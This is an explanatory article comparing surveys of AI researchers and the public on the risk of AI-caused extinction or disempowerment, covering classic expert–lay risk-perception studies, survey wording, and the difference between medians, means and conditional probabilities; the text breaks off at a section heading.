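# Are AI researchers more alarmed about AI catastrophe than the general public?

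## The usual gap between experts and the public, and the claim that AI reverses it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the expert–lay gap, the difference between how dangerous experts and the public think a technology is. Experts usually think it is safer than the public does. Toxicologists have worried less than the public about chemicals, and nuclear scientists have worried less about a storage site for radioactive waste.

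Artificial intelligence looks like an exception. A number of prominent researchers say that advanced AI might drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently unable to run its own affairs. In surveys of published AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of that outcome is about 5%. This is an odd thing for a profession to believe about its own work, and it has encouraged the idea that the usual gap is reversed for AI catastrophe, with specialists more alarmed than the public. The evidence for and against this idea, the inversion, comes almost entirely from surveys.

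A survey samples a few hundred or a few thousand people to represent a larger group, called the reference class. The results apply only to that group and to the question as worded. People who publish conference papers are one reference class, and US adults are another. Wording matters because the same person can give a low answer to "How likely is it?" and a high one to "How worried are you?"

### What Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein did

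The standard account of the gap comes from *Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979). The three psychologists asked four groups to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were, including handguns, surgery, swimming and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), university students, and business and professional people in the Active Club, a community service organisation. The fourth was a small group of professionals whom the psychologists counted as experts.

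Everyone considered the risk of dying from each of the 30 items across US society as a whole. They ranked the items from least to most risky, then gave the least risky a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

According to *Rating the Risks*, all three lay groups thought motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns were highly risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football were fairly safe. They disagreed about nuclear power, which the League members and the students ranked as the riskiest of the 30 items and the Active Club ranked eighth. The experts rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

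To find out what drove the ratings, the psychologists then checked how closely each group's ratings correlated with technical estimates of yearly deaths, which they had found for 25 of the 30 hazards. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no such relation. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives the correlations from the 1985 account of this work as 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Apparently, the experts had taken "risk" to mean deaths per year, while the lay groups had also considered other things.

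Part of the gap between lay and expert ratings came from the size of the worst case. The psychologists asked people how many deaths they expected in an average year, and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous next year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the official US assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the next year. People who judge such a technology by its average year will rate it very differently from people who judge it by a disastrous one, even if they agree on everything that has happened so far. The same applies to AI catastrophe, because nearly all of the danger lies in an event without precedent. But disaster played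 only a small part for most of the other 29 hazards, so it cannot explain the lay ratings as a whole.

Dread explained more of the risk ratings. All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. Its risks seemed involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed more familiar and less dreadful. Among lay people, ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to kill correlated closely with ratings of risk. Using those two qualities and people's own guesses at deaths in normal and disastrous years, the psychologists could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. It is harder to say how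 much unfamiliarity contributed by itself, because the qualities were correlated with each other. People tended to see the risks they ran voluntarily as well known and controllable too.

The experts' risk ratings had no relation to any of the nine qualities. Yet when asked about the qualities directly, the experts gave much the same answers as everybody else. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they left this out of their risk ratings. Two groups can therefore rate a risk differently even when they see the hazard in the same way, if one group is answering a narrower question.

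A year later, the same three psychologists returned to the nuclear dispute in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They described opponents of nuclear power who expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. The industry thought an accident was extremely unlikely and expected layers of safety systems to limit the damage if one happened. The psychologists called this difference a "perception gap" and thought it reinforced itself, because the public suspected the experts of understating the danger while the experts complained that the public was too emotional.

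Slovic and colleagues did not side with the experts. They argued that fear of nuclear power was not irrational, because the facts were in dispute and nobody could check such tiny probabilities against experience. Experts had also been wrong before, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils, and those who have to go beyond their data can be as overconfident as anyone else. In one test they recount, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. Three or four of the ranges should have contained it, but none did.

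### How regular the gap is

Studies like these led to the common belief that experts see less risk than the public and judge it more accurately. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little empirical evidence for either claim. They argued that the early research had weak methods and that social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the more recent comparisons.

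The details are rather damaging to the classic study. As Wright and colleagues point out, it had just 15 experts. The hazards included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans, and it is hard to imagine anyone with professional knowledge of all of them. The lay groups also had no clear indication that their answers would be judged against death counts. And the experts gave higher numbers than every lay group for 26 of the 30 hazards, the opposite of what the study's reputation suggests.

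The scale may partly explain that last result. Everyone's least risky item was set at 10, and the experts spread their ratings over a much wider range than the lay groups did, which would raise most of their other ratings. But if the scale produced the result, the raw ratings can't be used to show that experts see less risk in general either. The study does support the claim that the groups ranked hazards differently, most notably nuclear power.

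Later studies, in which the experts had a closer connection with the hazard, better support the usual pattern. They compared lay people with toxicologists, computer scientists (on the millennium bug), nuclear scientists and aquatic scientists. Wright and colleagues accept that the experts in these studies generally saw less risk, but they name two exceptions. Managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production had views similar to those of lay people, and students rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. The size of the gap also depends on the subject and the questions asked.

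Rowe and Wright's demographic objection applies to this later work too. Age, education and gender all correlate with how people judge risk, and expert samples differ from the public in all three as well as in expertise. AI surveys have the same problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers, of whom 81% described themselves as male and 71% had a doctorate. If men rate most hazards lower than women do, a sample that is four-fifths male would look calmer than the public even if knowing about AI made no difference to anyone's opinion. This imbalance would help produce the usual gap and hide a reversal, so a clear reversal despite it would be more striking.

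There is less evidence about accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, could find only one earlier test of whether experts come closer to the true death rates, the one with the 15 experts. They ran their own with life insurance underwriters and university students. By their later account, both groups ranked the causes of death reasonably well but overestimated the rates. The students were no worse than the underwriters at estimating the rates directly. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more deadly one cause was than another, though like the students, they understated the larger ratios.

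Wright and colleagues favour feedback as the explanation. Weather forecasters give excellent probabilities because they can check their forecasts against the weather the next day. An underwriter may have to wait 20 years to learn that a policy was a mistake, and someone who assesses the risk of major nuclear accidents may never learn whether an estimate was wrong. They argue that experts' estimates deserve suspicion when the events in question happen rarely or never. Nobody has had feedback on predictions of human extinction, so if AI researchers do turn out to be more alarmed than the public, their profession alone doesn't ensure that they are more accurate.

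### Nanotechnology, where scientists worried more

The reversal has a precedent of sorts in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) used identically worded questions to survey 1,015 US adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post in 2007. The study avoided some of the faults that Rowe and Wright had complained of. Its experts came from a list of roughly 1,000 US scientists whose work on nanotechnology other papers had cited at least five times, so there was little doubt that they knew the subject.

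The survey covered seven possible drawbacks. The scientists were more concerned than the public about two of them, more pollution and new health problems. Over 30% of scientists were concerned about health problems, compared with 20% of the public, according to the press release as relayed in Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). The public was more concerned about the other five, which were loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists also expected larger benefits than the public did.

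University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* begins with the exceptions, the two risks that worried scientists more than the public. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, likewise wrote of a "noteworthy reversal" in *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), although it also recorded that the public saw higher risks in many other areas. Earlier in 2007, the same journal had published *Risks and nanotechnology*, a letter by Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, which reported that the public was more concerned than experts and industry. That study compared 375 lay people with 46 experts in Switzerland. So within one year, studies of the same technology found both the usual gap and its reversal, and both could be right, since the samples and questions were different.

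To explain the two reversed items, Scheufele and colleagues noted that scientists and officials had been debating the lack of research on the safety of nanomaterials for some time, and that pressure groups had been lobbying regulators. Hardly any of this reached the newspapers. Most coverage was favourable, and people were not thinking much about health or the environment. Dietram Scheufele, the lead author, added in the press release that the scientists were worried about the missing research and were not reporting actual problems. Their position was "we don't know. The research hasn't been done."

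The precedent shows that specialists can worry more than the public about their own technology, at least about particular risks that they discuss among themselves. But it is weaker evidence for an inversion about AI catastrophe than it looks. The media have given extinction from AI plenty of attention, so the public has had ample opportunity to hear about it. Also, self-replicating robots are the closest of the seven drawbacks to a machine catastrophe, and the usual gap held there, with about one in ten members of the public seeing a risk compared with one in twenty researchers.

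### The inversion as an argument

People tend to assert the inversion in a sentence, without setting out what would have to be true for it to hold. Reconstructed as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Experts normally rate the risks of a technology lower than the public does.
2. AI researchers give high odds of catastrophe.
3. The public gives lower odds, or worries less.
4. The figures for the two groups measure the same thing.

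If the last three claims are true, AI researchers are more alarmed about catastrophe than the public is. This reverses the usual gap between experts and the public only if the first claim is also true.

Experts tend to see less risk in a technology than the public does, and this holds for AI when the questions are about the technology in general. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated short scenarios about AI, drawn from a set of 71. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in an official survey. So if AI reverses the usual gap, it does so only on the question of catastrophe.

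Premise 2 is well supported, as long as "AI researchers" isn't taken to mean all of them. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, as putting the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. It also names two well-known dissenters, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes: 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for LeCun. Estimates this far apart are a reason to distrust claims about what "experts believe". Still, 5% is one chance in 20. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of its worst accident at about one in two million. Even allowing that this was for a single year, 5% is a very high probability for people to give to the extinction or permanent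 disempowerment of their own species.

Most of the dispute is about premises 3 and 4.

Writers often don't check premise 3. They quote the researchers' percentage and assume that ordinary people have never thought about the matter. But polls do ask the public about AI catastrophe, and some of the results contradict the premise. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared US voters with AI experts across 18 scenarios and found that the voters thought existential risks more likely than the experts did. If the two groups agreed, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. This is one study, and others may find something different, but it shows that premise 3 needs evidence of its own.

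Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it concerns the questions, which people usually leave out when they quote the answers. If a researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline and a voter says she is "very concerned" about AI, their answers don't show which of them is more alarmed. Even in the classic study, where every group rated the same hazards on the same scale, experts and lay people seem to have meant different things by "risk". The AI questions often differ in the event, the period or the form of the answer as well. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction at all, because they think such questions obscure how varied and uncertain scientific opinion is. They instead asked each researcher to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. That is consistent with a typical answer of 5%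 to the probability question, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

### Median, mean and conditional probability

Even when two percentages refer to the same event, they may summarise the answers differently. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer when they are listed in order, which is 5%. It would be the same however far above 5% the two higher answers were.

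The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The five answers add up to 80, so the mean is 16%. If the most worried researcher's answer dropped from 64% to 14%, the sum would fall to 30 and the mean to 6%, while the median would stay at 5%. A few very high answers can therefore move the mean far from what the typical respondent thinks.

Real surveys of AI researchers look much like the first of these two cases. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Both are correct, so a writer can make researchers sound relaxed by quoting the median or alarmed by quoting the mean. But it is not legitimate to compare one group's mean with the other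 group's median, because two groups with the same opinions could then appear to differ by a factor of three.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that something else happens. The assumption that matters most for AI is that somebody builds high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Take a researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI this century, and a 10% chance that HLMI leads to catastrophe if it comes. The 10% is conditional. To get the overall chance of a catastrophe from HLMI this century, multiply the two:

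0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%.

So the same person, with the same beliefs, can truthfully answer "10%" to one question and "5%" to another. People who work with probabilities for a living also confuse conditional and overall probabilities. Wright and colleagues cite a review of the medical literature on breast cancer which found that physicians misunderstood how the overall chance of cancer relates to the chance of a positive test in a woman who has it. The mistake is even easier to make with AI surveys, because the condition is in the question and people tend to leave it out when they quote the answer. When a researcher's 10% "if HLMI is built" is then compared with a member of the public's 5% "this century", the researcher seems more alarmed, even if both hold the same beliefs.

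## Probability, worry, priority and overall judgement as different measures of alarm

A percentage is only one measure of alarm. Someone who calls AI researchers "alarmed" about catastrophe could mean any of four things:

- probability: how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is
- worry: how much the prospect troubles them
- priority: where it ranks among their other concerns
- overall judgement: whether they expect AI to do more harm than good

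Probability, worry, priority and overall judgement can indicate different levels of alarm about AI, though they usually agree for familiar dangers. People who think their house will probably flood, for example, also worry about floods, make flood defences a high priority and wish they had bought a different house.

A researcher who builds software for reading medical scans might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, but also expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer. Her main worry might be misuse, because criminals already use cloned voices to rob people, while extinction seems remote and she doesn't know what she could do about it. In a survey, she would say that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. A retired bus driver might put the chance of extinction at 1%, but dislike AI and think about it often, because it threatens his daughter's job and he can no longer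 reach a person at his bank. He would say that the risks outweigh the benefits.

If alarm is measured by probability, the researcher is more alarmed, because his estimate of the chance of extinction is ten times the bus driver's. If it is measured by worry or overall judgement, the bus driver is more alarmed. If it is measured by priority, neither is especially alarmed about extinction, since neither puts it first.

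The researcher's two answers seem to conflict, because it is hard to see which benefits would make up for a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. But she may have been thinking of today's AI when she answered the question about benefits, or she may believe that AI will also prevent other disasters. She may also never have compared the two answers, because surveys rarely ask people to reconcile them. Whatever the reason, nobody could infer her 10% estimate from her overall judgement.

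The case that AI researchers are more alarmed than the public rests mostly on probability estimates, especially from surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asked published AI researchers for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Several teams have compared specialists with the public on worry, priority and overall judgement, and have rarely found the specialists more alarmed.

### Researchers have a better opinion of AI

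The largest of these comparisons is by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They reused questions from a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics. The risks outweighed the benefits according to 9% of researchers and 28% of the public, and the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks according to 87% of researchers and 57% of the public. The gap was wider on whether AI has benefits at all, with fewer than 1% of researchers saying they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

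The survey team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on the website arXiv. They report a 7.6% response rate, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. As the team accept, the people who replied were probably more interested than most in AI's effects on society, and nobody knows what the rest would have said.

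The comparison also sets a global sample against a national one. The researchers worked in 92 countries, with only 11% of them in the UK, and they answered at least half a year after the public did. The team found no substantial divergence between the UK researchers and the others on any major issue, which removes some of the doubt, but still warns against reading the comparison too precisely. That caution seems right, although the gap of 19 percentage points could shrink considerably without disappearing.

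McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center surveyed experts and the public in the same country at about the same time. Their report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, covers 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts surveyed between August and October. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Asked about themselves, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm.

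These experts come from a different population than the London team's. McClain and colleagues found them among authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of which were about business, policy or ethics. There are no reliable figures on who works in AI, so they couldn't weight the answers to match the profession. The results therefore represent only the experts who replied.

Expert samples are mostly male, and men tend to worry less, but in the American data this cannot explain much of the gap between experts and the public. Men were much more positive than women in both groups. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Female experts were therefore still more positive than men in the public. If half the experts had been women, the overall expert figure would have been about 50%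 instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Education could explain some of the remaining gap.

### Most of the gap is about benefits

People can reach a favourable overall judgement of AI by seeing little risk or by seeing a lot of benefit, so researchers can judge it more favourably than the public does without seeing less danger in it.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) measured the two separately. In March and April 2022, Bao surveyed US-based researchers who had published on AI, and compared the 2,352 who replied with a sample of the US public from 2020. Respondents rated how likely AI was to produce each of five benefits and five risks, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The risks included worse inequality, threats to personal liberty and too much power for some people.

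Both groups rated the five risks 4.6 on average, but the researchers rated the five benefits higher than the public did (4.8 against 3.9), especially those for health and the economy. So the researchers viewed AI more favourably, though they saw no less risk in it.

Bao then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of researchers, at 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits, and she calls them ambivalent. Another 23% expected high benefits and fairly low risks, and the public had no such group. Sceptics, who expected high risks and less benefit, made up 21% of the researchers and 33% of the public.

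In 2025, Bao, Calice and Brossard published a journal article on the researchers that used somewhat different groups. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it classed 40.9% of researchers and 21.2% of the public as ambivalent, 20.6% and 4.4% as positive, and 9.5% and 25.3% as sceptical. The share of researchers classed as sceptical fell by more than half between the two analyses, which is a reason not to rely on the exact size of any group. But about 41% of researchers were ambivalent in both.

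The imaginary researcher with her 10% estimate would fit well among the ambivalent. Such people may well say that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and they would look unworried in a survey that asked nothing else. Bao's data can't show how many of them fear extinction, because extinction wasn't one of the five risks. The data also predate the release of ChatGPT, and the public answered two years before the researchers.

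The German study by Brauner and colleagues makes it possible to work out how much of the gap comes from risk and how much from benefit. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 scenarios on six-point scales. They judged how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100 and found these averages:

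| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Here the experts did see less risk, unlike Bao's researchers. Brauner and colleagues then calculated, for each group, the formula that best predicted people's overall judgements from their ratings of risk and benefit. On the same scale, the formulas are:

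Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Ten extra points of perceived risk go with an overall judgement about 2 points lower among the experts and 3.6 points lower among the public. Benefit counted for about three times as much as risk with the experts and about twice as much with the public. The team conclude that experts discount risk more heavily, and that is true of the formulas. But it does little to explain why the experts' overall judgement was better. To see this, put the experts' average ratings into their own formula:

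−10.1 − (0.195 × 19.3) + (0.623 × 15.3) = −4.3

This is close to their actual average of −4.0. Now keep the experts' formula, but use the public's ratings of risk and benefit:

−10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2) = −20.1

The result is almost exactly the public's actual average of −19.7, so if the experts had seen the same risks and benefits as the public, they would have thought about as badly of AI as the public does. About 13 points of the 16-point drop come from the lower perceived benefit and only 3 from the higher perceived risk. With the public's formula, risk explains more of the difference, but benefit still explains about 70% of it.

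The formulas in this calculation describe only how the ratings correlate, and people who already dislike AI may call it useless because they dislike it. The sample also had only 119 experts, recruited partly through the team's own contacts, and 11 of them claimed no more than basic knowledge of AI. Still, together with Bao's results, the calculation suggests that the gap in overall judgement is mostly a disagreement about how useful AI will be, so the gap is weak evidence about who is more afraid of AI.

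Brauner and colleagues' list of scenarios included "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans". The public rated both as more likely than the experts did. These ratings measure probability, though on a six-point scale instead of in percentages, and they count against the inversion. They are more striking because the experts expected AI to achieve more in the next ten years, rating the scenarios in general as more likely than the public did.

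### Worry depends on what the worry is about

One survey question about worry seems to show the same pattern as overall judgement. McClain and colleagues asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the experts, 47% were more excited and 15% more concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. The remaining 38% of each group did not lean either way.

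But people who answer this question have to weigh their concern against their excitement, so someone who is very concerned about AI but even more excited about it counts as excited. If many researchers are ambivalent, as Bao found, their answers will leave out much of their concern.

Questions about particular harms don't have this problem, and they produce a much less regular pattern. McClain and colleagues also asked how concerned people were about specific effects of AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, a US research centre, asked a national sample of adults and a worldwide group of experts how AI would affect various parts of life by 2040. The answers show which harms each group expects, but not how the group feels about those harms.

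| Possible harm | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 25% | 56% | McClain and colleagues |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | McClain and colleagues |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% | McClain and colleagues |
| Inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | McClain and colleagues |
| Employment opportunities | 43% | 55% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
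| Privacy | 79% | 66% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Wealth inequality | 70% | 37% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |

The figures from McClain and colleagues are the shares who were extremely or very concerned, and the centre's are the shares who expected AI to do more harm than good in that area. The centre calls its canvass of experts non-scientific, so its figures can't be generalised to all AI experts, but they show that one group of specialists can be gloomier than the public about several harms and more hopeful about another.

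In both surveys, the public worried more than the experts about jobs. People who work in AI may feel more secure than most about their own jobs. On bias and false information, McClain and colleagues found hardly any gap between the two groups. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers the official British survey's list of possible negative effects, the researchers chose the same top three as the public: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The lists differed only at fourth place, where the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose less social contact.

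A person's general attitude toward AI is a poor guide to how much they worry about any one harm. The experts in the American survey were far less concerned about AI overall than the public, but just as concerned about bias. They could even be more worried than the public about extinction. The only way to find out is to ask about extinction directly, and pollsters have mostly asked the public.

### Few researchers put extinction first

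Researchers look calmest about catastrophe when alarm is measured by priority. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4% of answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

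The team present this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to long-term risks. It is fair evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but the exact figure depends on how the team drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI systems won't follow human values or stay under human control, separately from extinction, at 4.0% of the answers. The two worries are closely related, because loss of control is the usual explanation of how AI could cause extinction. If no answer fell into both categories, together they would make up 7.4% and rank fourth, just ahead of jobs.

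Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She still considers these fears a small part of the whole, with good reason. Other categories would also grow if the team merged them, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

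The answers about misuse are hard to interpret because, as Karanam notes, few of them described a particular case. Someone who fears that AI will fall into "the wrong hands" could be thinking of fake product reviews or an engineered plague. One of the clearer answers came from a respondent who was worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

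Even with better categories, the survey would not measure probability. The result could have been the same 3% whether everyone outside that small group put the chance of extinction at 10% or at zero, so it neither confirms nor refutes the probabilities that researchers give in other surveys.

Probability may affect priority to some extent, though. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, but people generally use it for AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% of them did, compared with 1% of the others. It makes sense that people who doubt AGI will arrive rarely put its dangers first.

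### The public doesn't put extinction first either

When Pew asked US adults to describe the main risks of AI to society in their own words, the most common concerns were not about extinction but about personal and social decline, such as the loss of creativity, critical thinking and relationships. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. One teacher feared that children would stop developing their own curiosity because AI would spare them the struggle of learning. A notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two films about murderous machines, so some did have catastrophe in mind.

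The gap between probability and priority is especially wide in a recent American poll. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% of voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

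These numbers imply that only about 2% of voters both called extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who called extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73, or 5%, put AI in their top two. The published figures are rounded, which matters with groups this small. Still, believing AI will probably end humanity seems to make very little difference to whether a voter treats it as an important issue.

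This strange result has more than one possible explanation. Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. He expects opinion to move quickly if that happens, as he says it did after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Another possibility is that many of the 27% don't believe what they told the pollster. Calling extinction "likely" in a survey has no consequences for them, and they may do it to express a general dislike of AI. The poll doesn't show whether the 6% understates voters' alarm, as Jain's explanation implies, or the 27% overstates it, as the second explanation implies.

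The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because voters could choose only two issues from all of politics. A person can fear extinction and still choose the cost of living and health care, perhaps because an election seems able to change those.

The voters' 6% isn't comparable to the 3% of researchers who named existential risk, because the researchers were choosing among worries about AI and the voters were choosing among political issues. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two also did not call extinction likely, so most of them must have had some other concern in mind.

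## What published AI researchers answer when asked for a probability

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. The much-quoted 2023 figures date from October of that year, so they are now three years old.

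The surveys cover people who had recently published at leading AI venues, whatever branch of AI they work in. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023, it wrote to every author from five conferences and a journal whose address it could find, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. Few respondents specialise in the dangers of advanced AI. Only 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

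### Four questions about the worst outcome

Everyone in the 2023 survey answered a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. AI Impacts told them to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and asked how "positive or negative" they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

- extremely good, with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as the example
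- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with "human extinction" as the example

At the end of the survey, each person also answered one of three further questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

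- The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" this outcome and had no deadline.
- The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it, also without a deadline.
- The 100-year version had the same words as the general version, followed by "within the next 100 years".

These were the answers in 2023:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
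|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | on a graph | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | on a graph | 41% |

The 16.2% comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and the rest from Grace and colleagues, who plot the two missing means on a graph. They describe the last column as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be correct, because the table puts 51% of answers to the control version in that column, and with a median of 10%, no more than half of them can have been above 10%.

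The median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the control version should get answers no higher than the general one. But the two versions went to different people, and the shares who gave 10% or more (51% and 47%) are close enough that the difference could be chance. Because so many people answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

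The mean answer was 9% on the five-outcome question and 16.2% on the general version. This difference is harder to attribute to different people answering, because everyone who answered the general version had also answered the five-outcome question. If anything, the five-outcome question should get higher answers, since it assumes that HLMI exists. One plausible reason it doesn't is that dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for the worst one. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but not for the means.

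The deadline made a smaller difference, perhaps because most respondents doubted that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a forum post about the results, thought it "far-fetched" that much of the risk lies that far off.

### Why the mean is three times the median

In the general version of the question, at least half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or lower, and 47% put it at 10% or higher. At most 3% fell in between, so the answers didn't cluster around 5%.

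The second group must have given some very high answers, as a little arithmetic shows. Even if everyone in the lower half had answered exactly 5%, they would have contributed only half of 5, or 2.5 percentage points, to the mean. The upper half must have contributed the other 13.7 points of the 16.2, so their average answer was at least

13.7 ÷ 0.5 = 27.4%.

A researcher in the upper half therefore gave, on average, more than a one-in-four chance of extinction or disempowerment.

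Some press coverage confuses the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was more than three times as high. Despite its hostile headline, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the figure more accurately, saying that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

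### Most respondents thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones

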